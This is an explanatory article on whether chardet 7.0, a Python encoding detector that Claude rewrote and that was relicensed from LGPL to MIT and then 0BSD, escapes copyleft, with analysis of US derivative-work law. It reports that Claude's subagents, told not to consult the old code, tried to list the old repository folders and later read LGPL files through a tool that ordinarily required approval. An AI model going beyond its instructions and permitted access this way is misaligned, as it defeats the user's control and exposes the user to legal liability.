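# Does an AI-Assisted Rewrite Escape a Copyleft License? The Case of chardet 7.0

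## The chardet library, its license and the 2026 rewrite

chardet is an open source library for the Python programming language. It guesses which character encoding a piece of text uses, and people download it more than 130 million times a month. Mark Pilgrim, a programmer and author of books on Python, published the first version in 2006 under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), which requires modified versions to stay under the same license. On 2 March 2026 the library's maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released version 7.0.0. Claude, a large language model made by the company Anthropic, had written the code under Blanchard's direction, and the release carried the MIT license, which lets anyone reuse code even in closed products. Two days later Pilgrim objected in public that Blanchard had no right to change the license.

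The dispute drew attention well beyond chardet because other people could use the same method on other software. Corbet (2026) wrote in *The relicensing of chardet* that if telling a language model to rewrite a program is enough to remove the conditions on it, then licenses like the LGPL have a dim future, and perhaps other software licenses do too. As of December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on such a rewrite.

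### What chardet does and who has maintained it

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and an encoding is a table that matches bytes to characters. The same byte can stand for different characters in different encodings. According to chardet's *Changelog* (2026), the byte 0xD6 is Ö in Windows-1252, a common encoding for Western European languages, and ø in the older HP-Roman8. A plain text file usually has no label showing its encoding. If the German word "Öl" (oil) is saved in Windows-1252 and opened as HP-Roman8, it becomes "øl", which is Danish for beer. Since both are real words, only the surrounding text can show which one the writer meant.

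A detector therefore rules out encodings in which the bytes would be invalid, then looks among the rest for the one in which the text most resembles a real language. The result is a guess with a confidence score. When Python's developers discussed encoding detection on a mailing list in April 2008, one participant said that no program could get the answer right every time.

Pilgrim's version 1.0, dated 23 December 2006, was a Python translation of a detector that Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, had written in C++. In 2011 Pilgrim deleted his online accounts and left the internet. David Cramer, Erik Rose and Toshio Kuratomi contributed to new releases in 2012, and at the end of that year Ian Cordasco published charade, a separate copy of the project that ran on Python 3. In a blog post about the rewrite, Blanchard says he has maintained chardet since 2012, after he merged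 charade back into it. According to the changelog, the merged version came out in December 2013. Either way, Blanchard had maintained the code for more than twelve years by the time of the rewrite, and had added support for dozens of encodings and 38 languages.

On PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the description of the last version before the 2026 rewrite called chardet a continuation of Pilgrim's port and Cordasco's fork. Nobody had presented any earlier version as a fresh start either. Debian, a Linux distribution, lists Netscape, the Mozilla Foundation, Pilgrim, Cordasco and Blanchard in its copyright file for the package, so Blanchard was one of several copyright holders.

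### Copyright, copyleft and the three licenses

Copyright in a program arises as soon as someone writes it. Only the holder may copy the code, distribute it, or make a derivative work, meaning a new work based on the earlier one. But Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes ideas, procedures, processes and methods of operation from protection, however original they are. Copyright protects only expression, the particular way an author carried out the idea.

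Roughly speaking, copyright protects chardet's code but not the methods and facts it uses. Anyone may identify an encoding by counting how often certain pairs of bytes occur, because that is a method, and nobody owns the fact that 0xD6 means Ö in Windows-1252. Copyright does cover the Python code that Pilgrim and the later contributors wrote, and it can also cover the way they organised the program. Much of the argument over version 7.0.0 depends on how far protection extends beyond the literal code, which is difficult to determine.

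A license is permission from the copyright holder. *How do open source licenses work, and what do they leave out?* (Robertson, 2026) explains that an open source license gives that permission to everyone in advance. These licenses are either permissive or copyleft. Permissive licenses require credit and little else, while copyleft licenses allow the same uses but require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same license, with source code.

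Every chardet release before 7.0.0 was licensed under the LGPL, a copyleft license for libraries, in version 2.1 or any later version the recipient chose. Someone who changes the library and distributes the result must license that result under the LGPL, mark the changes and make the source code available. A program that only uses the library may have its own license, even a closed one, provided that its users can replace the library with a modified version and run the program with it. The ordinary GPL makes no such allowance, which is why the LGPL is called the "Lesser" GPL.

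The LGPL's copyleft condition applies to a "work based on the Library", which the license defines as the library itself or any derivative work under copyright law. The condition therefore extends exactly as far as copyright does. A competing detector that copies no protected expression is not bound by Pilgrim's license, even if it does the same job and accepts the same commands.

The MIT license requires only that copies and substantial portions of the software include its copyright notice and permission text. A company may use MIT code in a closed product without publishing the source code. 0BSD doesn't require even the notice. It lets anyone use, copy, modify and distribute the code for any purpose, and it disclaims any warranty.

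Moving a program from the LGPL to either of these licenses requires the consent of everyone whose protected expression is still in it. That was impractical for chardet, which had two decades of contributors, one of whom had disappeared. The alternative was for Blanchard to release a program that contained none of the other contributors' expression, which he says version 7.0.0 is.

### Why Blanchard wanted a new license

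Python's standard library is the collection of modules that come with every installation. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, describes inclusion in it as an implicit endorsement by Python's core team and notes that Python's policy calls for permissive licensing. Reedy (2008) had advised in *Encoding detection in the standard library?* that the library should wait until the community settled on a clear best option, because there was no correct algorithm, only competing rules of thumb. By 2015 chardet was arguably that option. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, asked Blanchard about its dependencies and the stability of its interface, but according to Blanchard, the attempt to add chardet then failed because of the LGPL.

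That account relies partly on memory, because van Rossum's replies survive but Blanchard's half of the exchange disappeared with a deleted Twitter account. Blanchard's wish to relicense is well documented, though. Blanchard openly considered a license change in 2014, and in a 2021 comment that Corbet quotes, regretted that there was no way to relicense code with an LGPL ancestor, adding, "Believe me, if we could, I would."

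It is less clear that the MIT license would have allowed chardet to be contributed to Python. Meeker notes that the Python Software Foundation's guidance names only two acceptable licenses for contributed code, the Academic Free License 2.1 and Apache 2.0. It lists neither MIT nor 0BSD, though Meeker sees no good reason for either to be an obstacle.

Blanchard's other motive was speed. The old design ran many small detectors, called probers, side by side over every byte of the input, and each new language added more of them. By Blanchard's figures, version 5.2.0 processed 55 files a second, and version 6.0.0, which added the 38 new languages, processed 11. Version 7.0.0 replaced the probers with a sequence of twelve stages, most of which either settle the answer or narrow the list of candidates. According to the changelog as first published, it is 41 times as fast as 6.0.0 when compiled with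 mypyc, a tool that turns Python into faster machine code, and 28 times as fast without compiling.

Accuracy also rose. On the 2,179 test files used for the release, version 7.0.0 got 96.8 percent right, 2.3 percentage points more than 6.0.0. The project has since changed its test set, and 6.0.0 scores far lower on the newer one, so scores from the two sets are not directly comparable. All of these scores come from Blanchard's own benchmarks.

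The gains matter to the dispute because some critics saw no purpose in the rewrite beyond shedding the license. One reader said so in the comments under Corbet's article, and another replied by citing the release notes. There is evidence that Blanchard wanted both to improve the library and to shed the license. In his first list of requirements, typed on a phone, he asked for a fast, accurate and clean design. He also asked for code "not based on any GPL or LGPL code" and for the result to keep the name chardet.

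### The release, the objection and the reply

Version 6.0.0, the last major version under the LGPL, came out on 22 February 2026. Blanchard started the rewrite three days later and finished it in five days. The changelog dates 7.0.0 to 2 March and describes it as a "ground-up, MIT-licensed rewrite" with the same package name and public interface (the functions that other programs call). Updating chardet in the usual way would replace the old program with the new one.

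On 4 March Pilgrim, who had been absent from public view for about fifteen years, opened issue #327 on the project's GitHub page, titled "No right to relicense this project". Pilgrim thanked the maintainers for their work, then argued that the LGPL requires anyone who modifies the code to release the result under the LGPL. Pilgrim called the claim of a complete rewrite "irrelevant" because the maintainers had had ample exposure to the original code. Pilgrim said they had therefore not followed a clean-room procedure, in which one team describes a program and a second team, which has never seen its code, writes a new one from the description. Pilgrim also argued that using a "fancy code generator" gave the maintainers no additional rights.

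Blanchard replied within a day or so, and Willison (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*. Blanchard agreed that he knew the old code intimately and that the separation a traditional clean room requires "did not exist here". He argued, however, that a clean room is only a means of making sure that new code does not derive from old code, and that one can also check the result directly. A plagiarism-detection tool had found at most 1.29 percent similarity between 7.0.0 and the release before it. He added that the work had begun in an empty repository, without access to the old source, and that Claude had instructions not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code. But his own review of the session logs later showed that Claude had read several old files, some at his request.

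Pilgrim and Blanchard hardly disagreed about Blanchard's knowledge of the old code, but they disagreed about what follows from it. Pilgrim's argument assumes that 7.0.0 is a modified version, which the LGPL would plainly cover, but that assumption is the point in dispute. He is correct that a code generator confers no rights, but Blanchard needs no rights from him if nothing protected from the old code survives in the new. Blanchard's argument relies heavily on a similarity score, which is a weakness. As Corbet observes, a program translated into another language would score very low on such a tool, and most people would still call it derived from the original.

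Keeping the name made the dispute worse. Corbet suspects that a new module called "detectchar", with the same interface, would have drawn far less criticism, and ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that independent code should have its own identity. Blanchard answers that a new name would have left most users on the slower version for years. A version number is not evidence of copying, though it is understandable that people read "chardet 7" as a modification of chardet 6. Meeker treats the name as a trademark matter, where twelve years of maintenance may count in Blanchard's favor.

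Blanchard changed the license again on 24 March, moving chardet from MIT to 0BSD with version 7.3.0, partly to avoid doubts about whether anyone can hold copyright in code that an AI wrote. The change also covered every earlier 7.x release, so later editions of the changelog describe 7.0.0 as 0BSD-licensed, although it was first released under MIT.

Nothing since then has settled the dispute. Blanchard has continued to publish new versions, and the latest, chardet 7.7.0 of 18 October 2026, is still under 0BSD. According to the project history, the new releases do not derive from the original code. As of early December, there was no sign of a lawsuit over the rewrite or of a decision to add chardet to the standard library, which had been the reason for changing the license.

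### Three separate questions

Much of the public argument ran together three questions that the law keeps apart.

Whether chardet 7.0.0 infringes the copyright in earlier versions depends on whether it contains protected expression from them, either in its lines of code or in its organisation. Richard Fontana, a lawyer who helped write version 3 of the GPL and the LGPL, commented that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any such material. Fontana therefore saw no basis so far for concluding that the release had to be under the LGPL.

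Blanchard knew the old code, and Claude had very probably trained on it. Pilgrim treats this exposure as decisive, but in US law it counts as evidence. A court can infer copying when whoever wrote the later work had access to the earlier one and the two are substantially similar in what copyright protects. Access is not seriously in doubt here, so the argument depends mostly on similarity.

Blanchard may also have no copyright to license in much of version 7, because US copyright requires a human author and Claude's output may not have one. In that case, the MIT license's notice requirement would have had little legal force. 0BSD has no such requirement, so the switch made this problem mostly harmless for users. The switch did not address Pilgrim's complaint, and Meeker calls the authorship question a red herring when it comes to infringement. Code that nobody owns can still infringe someone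 else's copyright, and a company that shipped it could not use the 0BSD license as a defense.

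## How the new code was made and which old files Claude read

Nearly everything known about how version 7.0.0 was written comes from Blanchard. He put the design documents and plans in the project's repository, and later published the transcripts of his sessions with Claude and a blog post listing the times Claude read old chardet code. The list contradicts part of his first account of the process. If the list is complete, Claude wrote the new detector without opening most of the old detection code.

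### From a list of requirements to a release

On 25 February, Blanchard typed a list of thirteen requirements. Besides banning GPL and LGPL code and keeping the name, he asked for the same public interface as before and no dependencies on other packages. The library had to run on both standard Python and PyPy, an alternative implementation. Any statistical models were to be trained on text from Hugging Face, a public host for datasets. He also ruled out very large Python dictionaries because they take so long to import. He seems to have learned this from the old code, since he counts about 282,800 lines of generated language models in version 6.0.0.

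Blanchard worked in Claude Code, a program that lets Claude read files, run commands and edit code on a developer's computer. He used a ready-made brainstorming routine to turn the list into a design document that set out the architecture he wanted. A detailed plan followed, which according to Willison goes through the rewrite stage by stage, starting with the tests and then the replacement code.

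Blanchard used Claude mainly for speed. He maintains chardet in his spare time and thought rewriting it alone would take months at best. He also expected people to doubt that code he typed himself was independent, and reasoned that Claude's choices would not come from his habits. That reasoning applies only to the choices he left to Claude, which did not include the architecture. He calls the arrangement only an approximation of a clean room.

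Besides starting with an empty repository and banning GPL and LGPL code, Blanchard told Claude not to look at the existing chardet code and restricted Claude Code's permissions. It could run commands in git, the program that records a project's history, without asking, but most other actions that reached beyond the project folder would ordinarily require his approval. A copy of the old code was in another folder on the same computer, the code was also public on GitHub, and the configuration he published blocks access to neither. Keeping Claude from reading it depended on Claude following the instruction or on Blanchard noticing and refusing a request.

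In his reply to Pilgrim, which Corbet quotes, Blanchard says he "reviewed, tested, and iterated on every piece of the result using Claude". According to a note in chardet's changelog, he reviewed all output and takes responsibility for it. The new code was about 4,000 lines of Python, short enough for one person to read in the time available. However, Blanchard does not describe comparing it with the old code as he worked, and the similarity scores he published are for finished releases.

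### Text in context and text in training data

Claude could draw on the old code if that code was in its context or its training data. The context is the text the model uses to generate each new piece of output, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any file it has opened. The model can therefore copy an open file line by line.

Unlike reading a file, training adjusts the model's numerical weights using an enormous body of text. Afterwards the model has no file to consult, although it can still reproduce some passages closely. When Blanchard asked Claude about the old library without giving it any sources, Claude described the architecture well but got details wrong and made up names for some constants.

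A developer can keep a file out of the context by refusing a request to open it, and a transcript will usually show whether he did. Once a model has been trained, nobody can keep a file out of its training data. Blanchard accepts that telling Claude not to use LGPL code makes it less likely to reproduce code from training but doesn't guarantee that it won't. His log therefore covers only the context, where he thinks the risk of word-for-word copying is greater.

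The chardet rewrite was far from the most direct way to rewrite a program with a model. Moumoula (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, studied rewrites in which the model starts with a working copy of the whole project. The operator pastes in a prompt to rewrite it and another to repair it, then sends only the word "Continue" until the new program passes a fixed set of tests. The original code was supposed to stay out of Blanchard's sessions, and the log records the exceptions.

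### The first two days

Claude first tried to reach the old code on 25 February. A subagent, a separate instance of Claude that the main session starts for a side task, tried to list every file in Blanchard's local copy of the old repository. Blanchard refused and interrupted the session. The subagent then tried to list the folder that held all his repositories, and he refused again. After he moved the empty repository to a folder that did not share a parent with the old code, Claude stopped searching for the old code in this way. Claude read no old code in this episode, but its instructions had not been enough to stop it from looking.

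On the same day, Blanchard told Claude to fetch `charsets.py`. This file lists encodings and their properties, including an "era" that separates, for example, modern web encodings from those of old Macs and mainframes. Users can limit detection to certain eras. Blanchard wanted the new version to classify encodings as 6.0.0 had, and the classifications went into the new code.

They probably did not come from training. The release notes in *pypi chardet 6.0.0* list this file as new in that version, which was released three days before the rewrite began. Blanchard says 5.2.0 was the latest version available when Anthropic trained the model.

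In another session that day, Blanchard directed Claude to two files that could help prepare training text for the statistical models. He told Claude that he had written all of `create_language_model.py` and was "comfortable with you looking at it for inspiration". The other file, `languages.py`, records which encodings each language uses. He warned Claude not to copy its code, because it was under the LGPL, but said its data was relevant.

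Three kinds of material from these files reached the new code:

- the map of languages to encodings
- tables of substitute characters, used when an encoding lacks a character (a curly quotation mark becomes a straight one)
- rules for splitting Vietnamese letters into the parts that the encoding Windows-1258 uses

Blanchard says the substitute pairs are identical in the old and new code because they are facts about encodings, and that the code around them is different. The old version used one function with a chain of conditions, while the new one stores the pairs as constants. His argument is convincing for the quotation mark, which has one obvious substitute, but less so for the map of languages, which he says he researched and compiled, since someone else might have drawn it up differently. His other defense for that file is that he wrote nearly all of it. In any case, from the first day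 Blanchard himself made exceptions to the rule against using LGPL code.

On 26 February Blanchard asked Claude to extend a benchmark script so that it could also run versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0. To learn how to call them, Claude opened each version's `__init__.py`, which defines the functions most users call. According to Blanchard, it extracted only the names and types of parameters. But the 6.0.0 file also contains the working code of `detect_all`, including a loop that goes through the probers and checks their confidence scores. Claude may not have needed to open the 6.0.0 source, because chardet's public documentation gives the same parameters. The task concerned the benchmark script and not the detector, so reading these files seems minor.

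### The reading of universaldetector.py

Blanchard says Claude's biggest exposure to the old code came in the session of 27 February. Claude was making version 7 accept four parameters from 6.0.0 so that programs written for the old version would keep working. One of these parameters, `should_rename_legacy`, makes chardet replace the name of an older encoding with that of a newer one that contains it.

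Blanchard had not asked Claude to read the old source for this. One subagent fetched the public documentation, and the main session sent another to research the old parameters. The subagents ended up reading all of `universaldetector.py` and `__init__.py` from version 6.0.0, using a tool that fetches files from GitHub. Under the settings Blanchard published, that would ordinarily have needed his approval, and he does not explain how the subagents got access. He may have approved the request without noticing what it was for, or other settings on his computer may have allowed it.

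`universaldetector.py`, about 567 lines long, was central to the old design. The old edition of chardet's *How it works* calls it the main entry point. *Source code for chardet.universaldetector*, by Pilgrim, Shalom and colleagues, shows that the file begins with the LGPL notice. Its code looks for a byte order mark, a few bytes at the start of a text that identify a Unicode encoding. It also counts null bytes to recognise UTF-16 and UTF-32, passes the text to the probers and picks the one with the highest confidence. All of this was in Claude's context while it generated code, which Blanchard admits was "exactly the kind of exposure I was trying to avoid".

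By his account, the subagents extracted the details needed for compatibility, including the 0.20 threshold below which the old detector normally discards a guess, the table for renaming older encodings, and the default behaviour of `should_rename_legacy`. An early 7.x copy of chardet's utilities module has the same threshold, and the early 7.x renaming table pairs ISO-8859-1 with Windows-1252 and EUC-KR with CP949, as the old one did.

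Programs may depend on these values, which is a good reason to keep them in a compatible replacement. The values could also have come from outside the session. A comment in the old table credits a public standard for web browsers, and Claude gave the threshold as 0.2 in a description it wrote from memory, which Blanchard published as *chardet architecture regurgitation*.

Blanchard's main defence is that he had committed the detection engine, the series of stages that does the guessing, two days before the subagents opened the file. A commit is a dated snapshot of the code in git. If Claude wrote a stage by 25 February, it cannot have copied that stage from a file that first entered its context on 27 February. Blanchard links separate commits for the components, including the checks for byte order marks and UTF-8, the statistical scoring and the orchestrator that runs the stages in order.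 This is good evidence because it does not depend on Claude having ignored what it read, but the dates don't show what Claude already knew from training.

The defence also covers only the engine as it stood before the reading, not the compatibility code from that session or any later changes to the engine before the release. The date of one overlap therefore matters. A comparison tool found that both `universaldetector.py` and the new `detector.py` count null bytes to recognise UTF-16 and UTF-32. Blanchard calls this a natural way to do it in Python, and the method does follow from the encodings themselves. The new edition of chardet's *How It Works* explains that null bytes between other bytes suggest UTF-16, and groups of three suggest UTF-32. None of the commits Blanchard lists is labelled as this check, though one of them may include it, so the list alone does not show when it was added.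 The repository's history should show this.

Blanchard also says that the compatibility code had bugs that took weeks to fix. This is weak evidence of independence, because an imperfect copy can have bugs too.

### The files Claude did not open

According to Blanchard, these parts of the old library never entered Claude's context during the rewrite:

- the prober files, such as `latin1prober.py`, `sbcharsetprober.py`, `mbcharsetprober.py` and `escprober.py`
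- the state machines, which check whether a sequence of bytes is valid in an encoding (`codingstatemachine.py`, `mbcssm.py` and `escsm.py`)
- the files on character frequency and distribution (`chardistribution.py`, `jpcntx.py` and every file whose name ends in `freq.py`)
- the language models, except for a search for the names of encodings in them

These files did most of the detection, so their absence counts heavily in Blanchard's favor. But his statement that none of the core detection code entered the context is true only if `universaldetector.py` does not count as core, and that file detected some encodings itself and chose among the probers' results. Blanchard also presents the log of readings as complete, although it omits the search through the language models. The omission hardly matters if the search returned only encoding names.

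Claude had other contact with the old library that Blanchard does not count as reading source. It ran old versions to compare their results and speed, read the public documentation, and saw bug reports that included file names and error traces. Python packages normally install as readable source files, so these tests put more copies of the old code where Claude could have read them. Blanchard says Claude observed only the output of the tests.

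The log covers old chardet code, not everything else that shaped the new version. Ahmed Tahri, who wrote the rival detector charset-normalizer, complains in its documentation that chardet 7 used some of its main ideas without credit, including the idea of first discarding every encoding in which the text cannot be decoded. Tahri also says that Blanchard's project imported charset-normalizer's test files. Since charset-normalizer is under the MIT license, the complaint has no bearing on Pilgrim's claim under the LGPL.

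### The early claim, the later log and who has checked them

On 5 March, three days after the release and before Blanchard published his log, Willison pointed out that the rewrite plan showed Claude looking at `charsets.py`, one of the old files. Blanchard had just told Pilgrim that he "started in an empty repository with no access to the old source tree". Blanchard had left the plan in the public repository himself, so it is not a separate record of the sessions, but it confirms the log on this file.

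The early claim is defensible as a description of how the rewrite started, since the repository was empty and Blanchard blocked the attempts to reach his local copy. It was wrong about the rewrite as a whole. Blanchard may not have known about `universaldetector.py` until he went through the transcripts, but he himself had asked Claude to read `charsets.py`, `create_language_model.py` and `languages.py` about a week before he replied to Pilgrim.

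Blanchard is much more candid in the later post, though its summary doesn't quite match its details. He says in the summary that subagents read old source code in three sessions despite his instructions. The log lists five sessions in which Claude read old files, and he had asked it to do so in three of those five.

Blanchard has an obvious stake in this account, but he disclosed the file access that most hurts his case, gave the identifier of each session, and published what he describes as unredacted transcripts. The transcripts can prove that Claude opened a file, but they can prove that it didn't open one only if the published set is complete, and outsiders have only Blanchard's word for that. The transcripts also don't record what he remembered of the old code, or looked up in it, while writing his requirements and prompts.

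As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent check of the transcripts. Meeker calls Blanchard's notes thoughtful and transparent and considers the rewrite one of the more conscientious efforts of its kind, but does not mention examining the transcripts. The academic paper *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) repeats the five-day timescale and the low similarity score, and describes AI rewrites in general as "clean-room by construction, or at least plausibly defensible as such". Blanchard's log does not support calling the chardet rewrite "clean-room by construction". Moumoula cites the similarity score as an example of the evidence people now offer for such rewrites, and takes no position on the dispute.

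## When a rewritten program is a derivative work

The LGPL covers chardet 7.0.0 only if its code contains protected expression from the old chardet. Blanchard's logs record what Claude read while writing the release, but that doesn't by itself settle the question. The method US courts use to decide it mostly favors Blanchard, because the old and new detectors do the same job with differently organised code. The doubtful material is a few small tables carried over from the old version.

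### What the statute and the license cover

Section 106(2) of the Copyright Act gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to prepare derivative works. Section 101 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* defines a derivative work as one "based upon one or more preexisting works". Its examples include translations, film versions and abridgments, and the list ends with "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted".

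In *Oracle International Corporation v. Rimini Street, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that a derivative work must actually incorporate the earlier work, "either literally or nonliterally". Rimini Street sells support for Oracle's business software and writes updates for it. A trial court had held that these updates were derivative works because they ran only with Oracle's programs, even where they contained none of Oracle's code. The Ninth Circuit vacated that ruling. It rejected a broad reading of the words "based upon", which taken alone could cover almost any program whose author had studied an earlier one.

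The judges reasoned from the statute's examples. A translated novel puts the original author's expression into a new language, and an abridgment keeps that expression in a shorter form. The judges also relied on two older cases about video games. One company sold extra levels for Duke Nukem 3D that contained none of its art files, yet the levels were derivative works because they continued the game's story. The Game Genie, a device that altered Nintendo games as they ran, was not a derivative work because it contained no part of those games, even though it was useless without them.

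Blanchard cites the Rimini decision for two points: a derivative work must incorporate the original's copyrighted material, and a program is not derivative merely because it works with the original. He is right about both, but the second helps him little because chardet 7.0.0 replaces the old library and does not run alongside it. The judges also remarked that even an extension or modification of a program is not a derivative work if it incorporates nothing from the original, which is more useful to him. By that standard, calling the release version 7 does not make it a derivative work. But material can be incorporated "nonliterally," so Blanchard cannot win just by showing that no line of the old code survives.

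The LGPL depends on the same concept, because its copyleft condition covers only the library and derivative works. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Lesser General Public License v2.1 only* (1999) explains that this includes a program containing any part of the library, whether copied exactly, modified or "translated straightforwardly into another language". The license still applies only to what copyright protects, so a program that takes only unprotected material, such as a fact about an encoding, is not a derivative work.

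Two other passages of the license support the same reading. Section 2 disclaims any intent to claim rights in "work written entirely by you". Under section 9, nobody has to accept the license, but nothing else gives permission to modify or distribute the library or its derivative works. So if 7.0.0 is not a derivative work, Blanchard needed no permission to release it, and the LGPL's conditions did not apply. He had accepted the license for the earlier releases, but it regulates only copying, distributing and modifying the library.

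Pilgrim is right that a modified version must stay under the LGPL. Under Section 2, independent parts of a program are exempt from the license only when someone distributes them separately. When they are distributed as part of a work based on the library, the LGPL covers them too. One protected file from the old chardet could therefore bring the whole of 7.0.0 under the license, at least until Blanchard removed it, so even small overlaps deserve a close look.

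### Literal and non-literal copying

Courts call a program's source code and its machine-readable object code its literal elements. Its non-literal elements are whatever else an author can contribute, such as its architecture and the way its modules fit together. In *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2023), the Federal Circuit compared the code to the words of a novel and the non-literal elements to the novel's chapters, characters and plot.

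Copyright can protect more than a work's literal text. Judge Learned Hand reasoned in 1930 that if protection stopped at the text, a plagiarist could escape by making "immaterial variations". Renaming every variable in a file, which a language model can do, is one such variation.

Section 102(b) limits copyright protection by excluding ideas, processes and methods of operation. The House report on the 1976 Act describes programs as literary works only to the extent that they contain the programmer's expression of ideas, as distinct from the ideas themselves. In a program, ideas and expression are hard to separate. In *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992), the Second Circuit contrasted a story about Humpty Dumpty's fall with a recipe for scrambled eggs, and placed programs nearer the recipe. It relied on *Baker v. Selden* (1879), in which the Supreme Court held that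 the author of a book explaining a bookkeeping system could not stop others from using the system or printing the ruled forms needed to use it.

An earlier decision, *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), gave the original author much broader protection. The Third Circuit treated a program's overall purpose as its idea and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. Under that rule, chardet's only idea would be guessing an encoding, and nearly every choice in its design would be protected. The Second Circuit rejected the rule because a program contains many ideas. Each subroutine has its own purpose and so may have its own idea.

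### The test from Computer Associates v. Altai

The usual test comes from Computer Associates v. Altai, a case about a rewrite. Computer Associates sold a job-scheduling program for IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, let it run on several operating systems. A programmer named Arney left for a competitor, Altai, took ADAPTER's source code with him and used it to write a similar component called OSCAR. About 30 percent of OSCAR 3.4 came from ADAPTER.

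Altai learned of the copying when Computer Associates sued in 1988. Altai locked Arney's copy away and had eight programmers who had not worked on OSCAR replace the copied parts, which took about six months. It accepted liability for version 3.4 and damages of $364,444. The appeal concerned the rewritten version 3.5, which Computer Associates said still had ADAPTER's structure.

The Second Circuit set out three steps for comparing the non-literal elements of two programs:

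1. **Abstraction.** The court takes the older program apart and describes it at increasing levels of generality. In Altai the levels were the object code, the source code, the parameter lists (the information that modules pass to one another), the services the program requests from the operating system, and the general outline.
2. **Filtration.** At each level the court removes what copyright does not protect. That includes ideas, and also any expression that efficiency dictates: if there are only one or two practical ways to do something, the expression has "merged" with the idea. The court also removes what outside factors dictate, such as the hardware, compatibility with other programs, the needs of the industry and widely accepted programming practice. Material in the public domain goes too.
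3. **Comparison.** The court asks whether the newer program copied any of what is left, and how important the copied part was to the older program as a whole.

The trial judge had filtered the newer program, but the Second Circuit preferred to start with the older one, partly because a court that focused on the defendant's program could underrate a small piece the defendant had taken that was vital to the original. For chardet, this means starting with the LGPL versions and asking which parts of them copyright protects.

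The court found that OSCAR 3.5 did not infringe. Almost no lines of its code matched ADAPTER's. A few parameter lists and macros (short instructions that trigger longer operations) resembled protected ones, but they contributed too little to the program to amount to infringement. The operating system and the connected programs determined the list of services. The two organisation charts were alike, but so simple and obvious that the trial judge gave the similarity no weight. Both courts assumed that Altai had access to ADAPTER's code while it made version 3.5, so the outcome depended only on similarity.

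According to the Federal Circuit, appeals courts including the Second, Fifth and Tenth Circuits have adopted this test, and courts vary it to fit the facts. The Altai judges admitted that the limits of protection for a program's structure were "not completely clear".

### The old and new detectors side by side

Blanchard has published a comparison of the versions, part by part. For the last LGPL release and the rewrite, it comes to this:

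| Task | Version 6.0.0 | Version 7.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall structure | Many probers run side by side and the most confident one wins | Twelve stages run in order, and most settle the answer or narrow the candidates |
| UTF-8 | A state machine with a confidence estimate | A direct check of byte ranges with a ratio |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | State machines and tables of character frequency | A validity check, then byte structure and byte-pair scores |
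| Single-byte encodings | Character pairs sorted into four classes of likelihood | Byte pairs compared by cosine similarity |
| Encodings that are nearly alike | A fixed table, three probers for Hebrew and seven special rules | Precomputed lists of the bytes that differ, plus votes by type of character |
| Language of the text | A by-product of which prober wins | A separate procedure with three levels |

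The overall structure differs in more than the order of steps. Each old prober was an object that kept state between calls. It processed the text piece by piece, updated a running confidence score and reported to a group prober, which selected the best of its members. The stages of 7.0.0 are functions that keep no state between calls.

The same check can be written in different ways. For example, the bytes 0xC4 0xE3 represent 你 ("you") in GB2312, a Chinese encoding, but are invalid in UTF-8, where 0xC4 starts a two-byte character that 0xE3 cannot complete. The old library detected this with a state machine, a table that gave the next state after each byte, and the second byte led to an error state. Version 7.0.0 has no such tables. It tests the byte ranges of UTF-8 directly and uses Python's built-in decoder to check whether text is valid in other multi-byte encodings.

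Scoring changed as well. For single-byte encodings, an old prober replaced each byte with its character's rank in order of frequency. It then looked up each pair of neighbouring characters in a table and assigned the pair to one of four classes: negative, unlikely, likely or positive. Version 7.0.0 drops the ranks and the classes and counts raw byte pairs, of which there are 256 × 256, or 65,536. If $x_i$ is the weighted count of pair $i$ in the text and $m_i$ is its weight in the model for some language and encoding, the score is

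$$\frac{\sum_i x_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}}$$

This is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the text and the model have the pairs in the same proportions and 0 when they have no pairs in common. The weighting gives more influence to pairs typical of only a few models.

### Filtering out methods and facts

The two programs have much in common at a higher level, which the table makes easy to overlook. Both look for a byte order mark, discard encodings in which the bytes are invalid, and score the remaining encodings by frequency. Both also count neighbouring pairs and divide the work in a similar way, with separate code for escape sequences, UTF-8, multi-byte encodings and single-byte encodings.

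Copyright protects little or none of this. The general procedure is a method, which section 102(b) excludes. The division of work follows largely from the encodings. For example, some Japanese encodings switch between character sets using escape sequences, so a detector that supports them has to look for those sequences.

Blanchard supports this with three other detectors. Henri Sivonen wrote chardetng for Firefox in Rust, without reusing code from Mozilla's old detector. The others are Google's Compact Encoding Detector (CED) and the one in IBM's ICU library. By Blanchard's account, all three check for byte order marks first, rule out encodings by validity, score the rest by frequency and eliminate candidates as confidence grows. This is good evidence that the techniques are standard, but weaker evidence that programmers reach them independently, since Sivonen worked at Mozilla and ICU drew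 on the same Mozilla research paper as chardet's ancestor. Blanchard does not need to show independence, though, because copyright lets anyone use a method, even if one person invented it.

At the next level down, the same detectors weaken Blanchard's case. chardetng applies hard elimination rules before it scores anything, while CED keeps a ranked list of probabilities and prunes it with increasingly strict thresholds. If competent programmers organised the same techniques so differently, neither efficiency nor the task dictated the old chardet's particular system of probers, group probers and running scores. A court might well find some protected expression in that system. Blanchard's claim that filtration leaves nothing protectable to compare therefore seems too strong as applied to the old program. His claim that the new program lacks this structure is better supported.

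Copyright also does not cover facts. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* gives the names and addresses in a telephone directory as an example. The characters assigned to each byte in Windows-1252 are facts of the same kind. So is the pattern of null bytes in UTF-16, and both versions count these bytes. Blanchard argues that there are only so many ways to count null bytes in Python. That is an application of the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect an author's choice among so few options.

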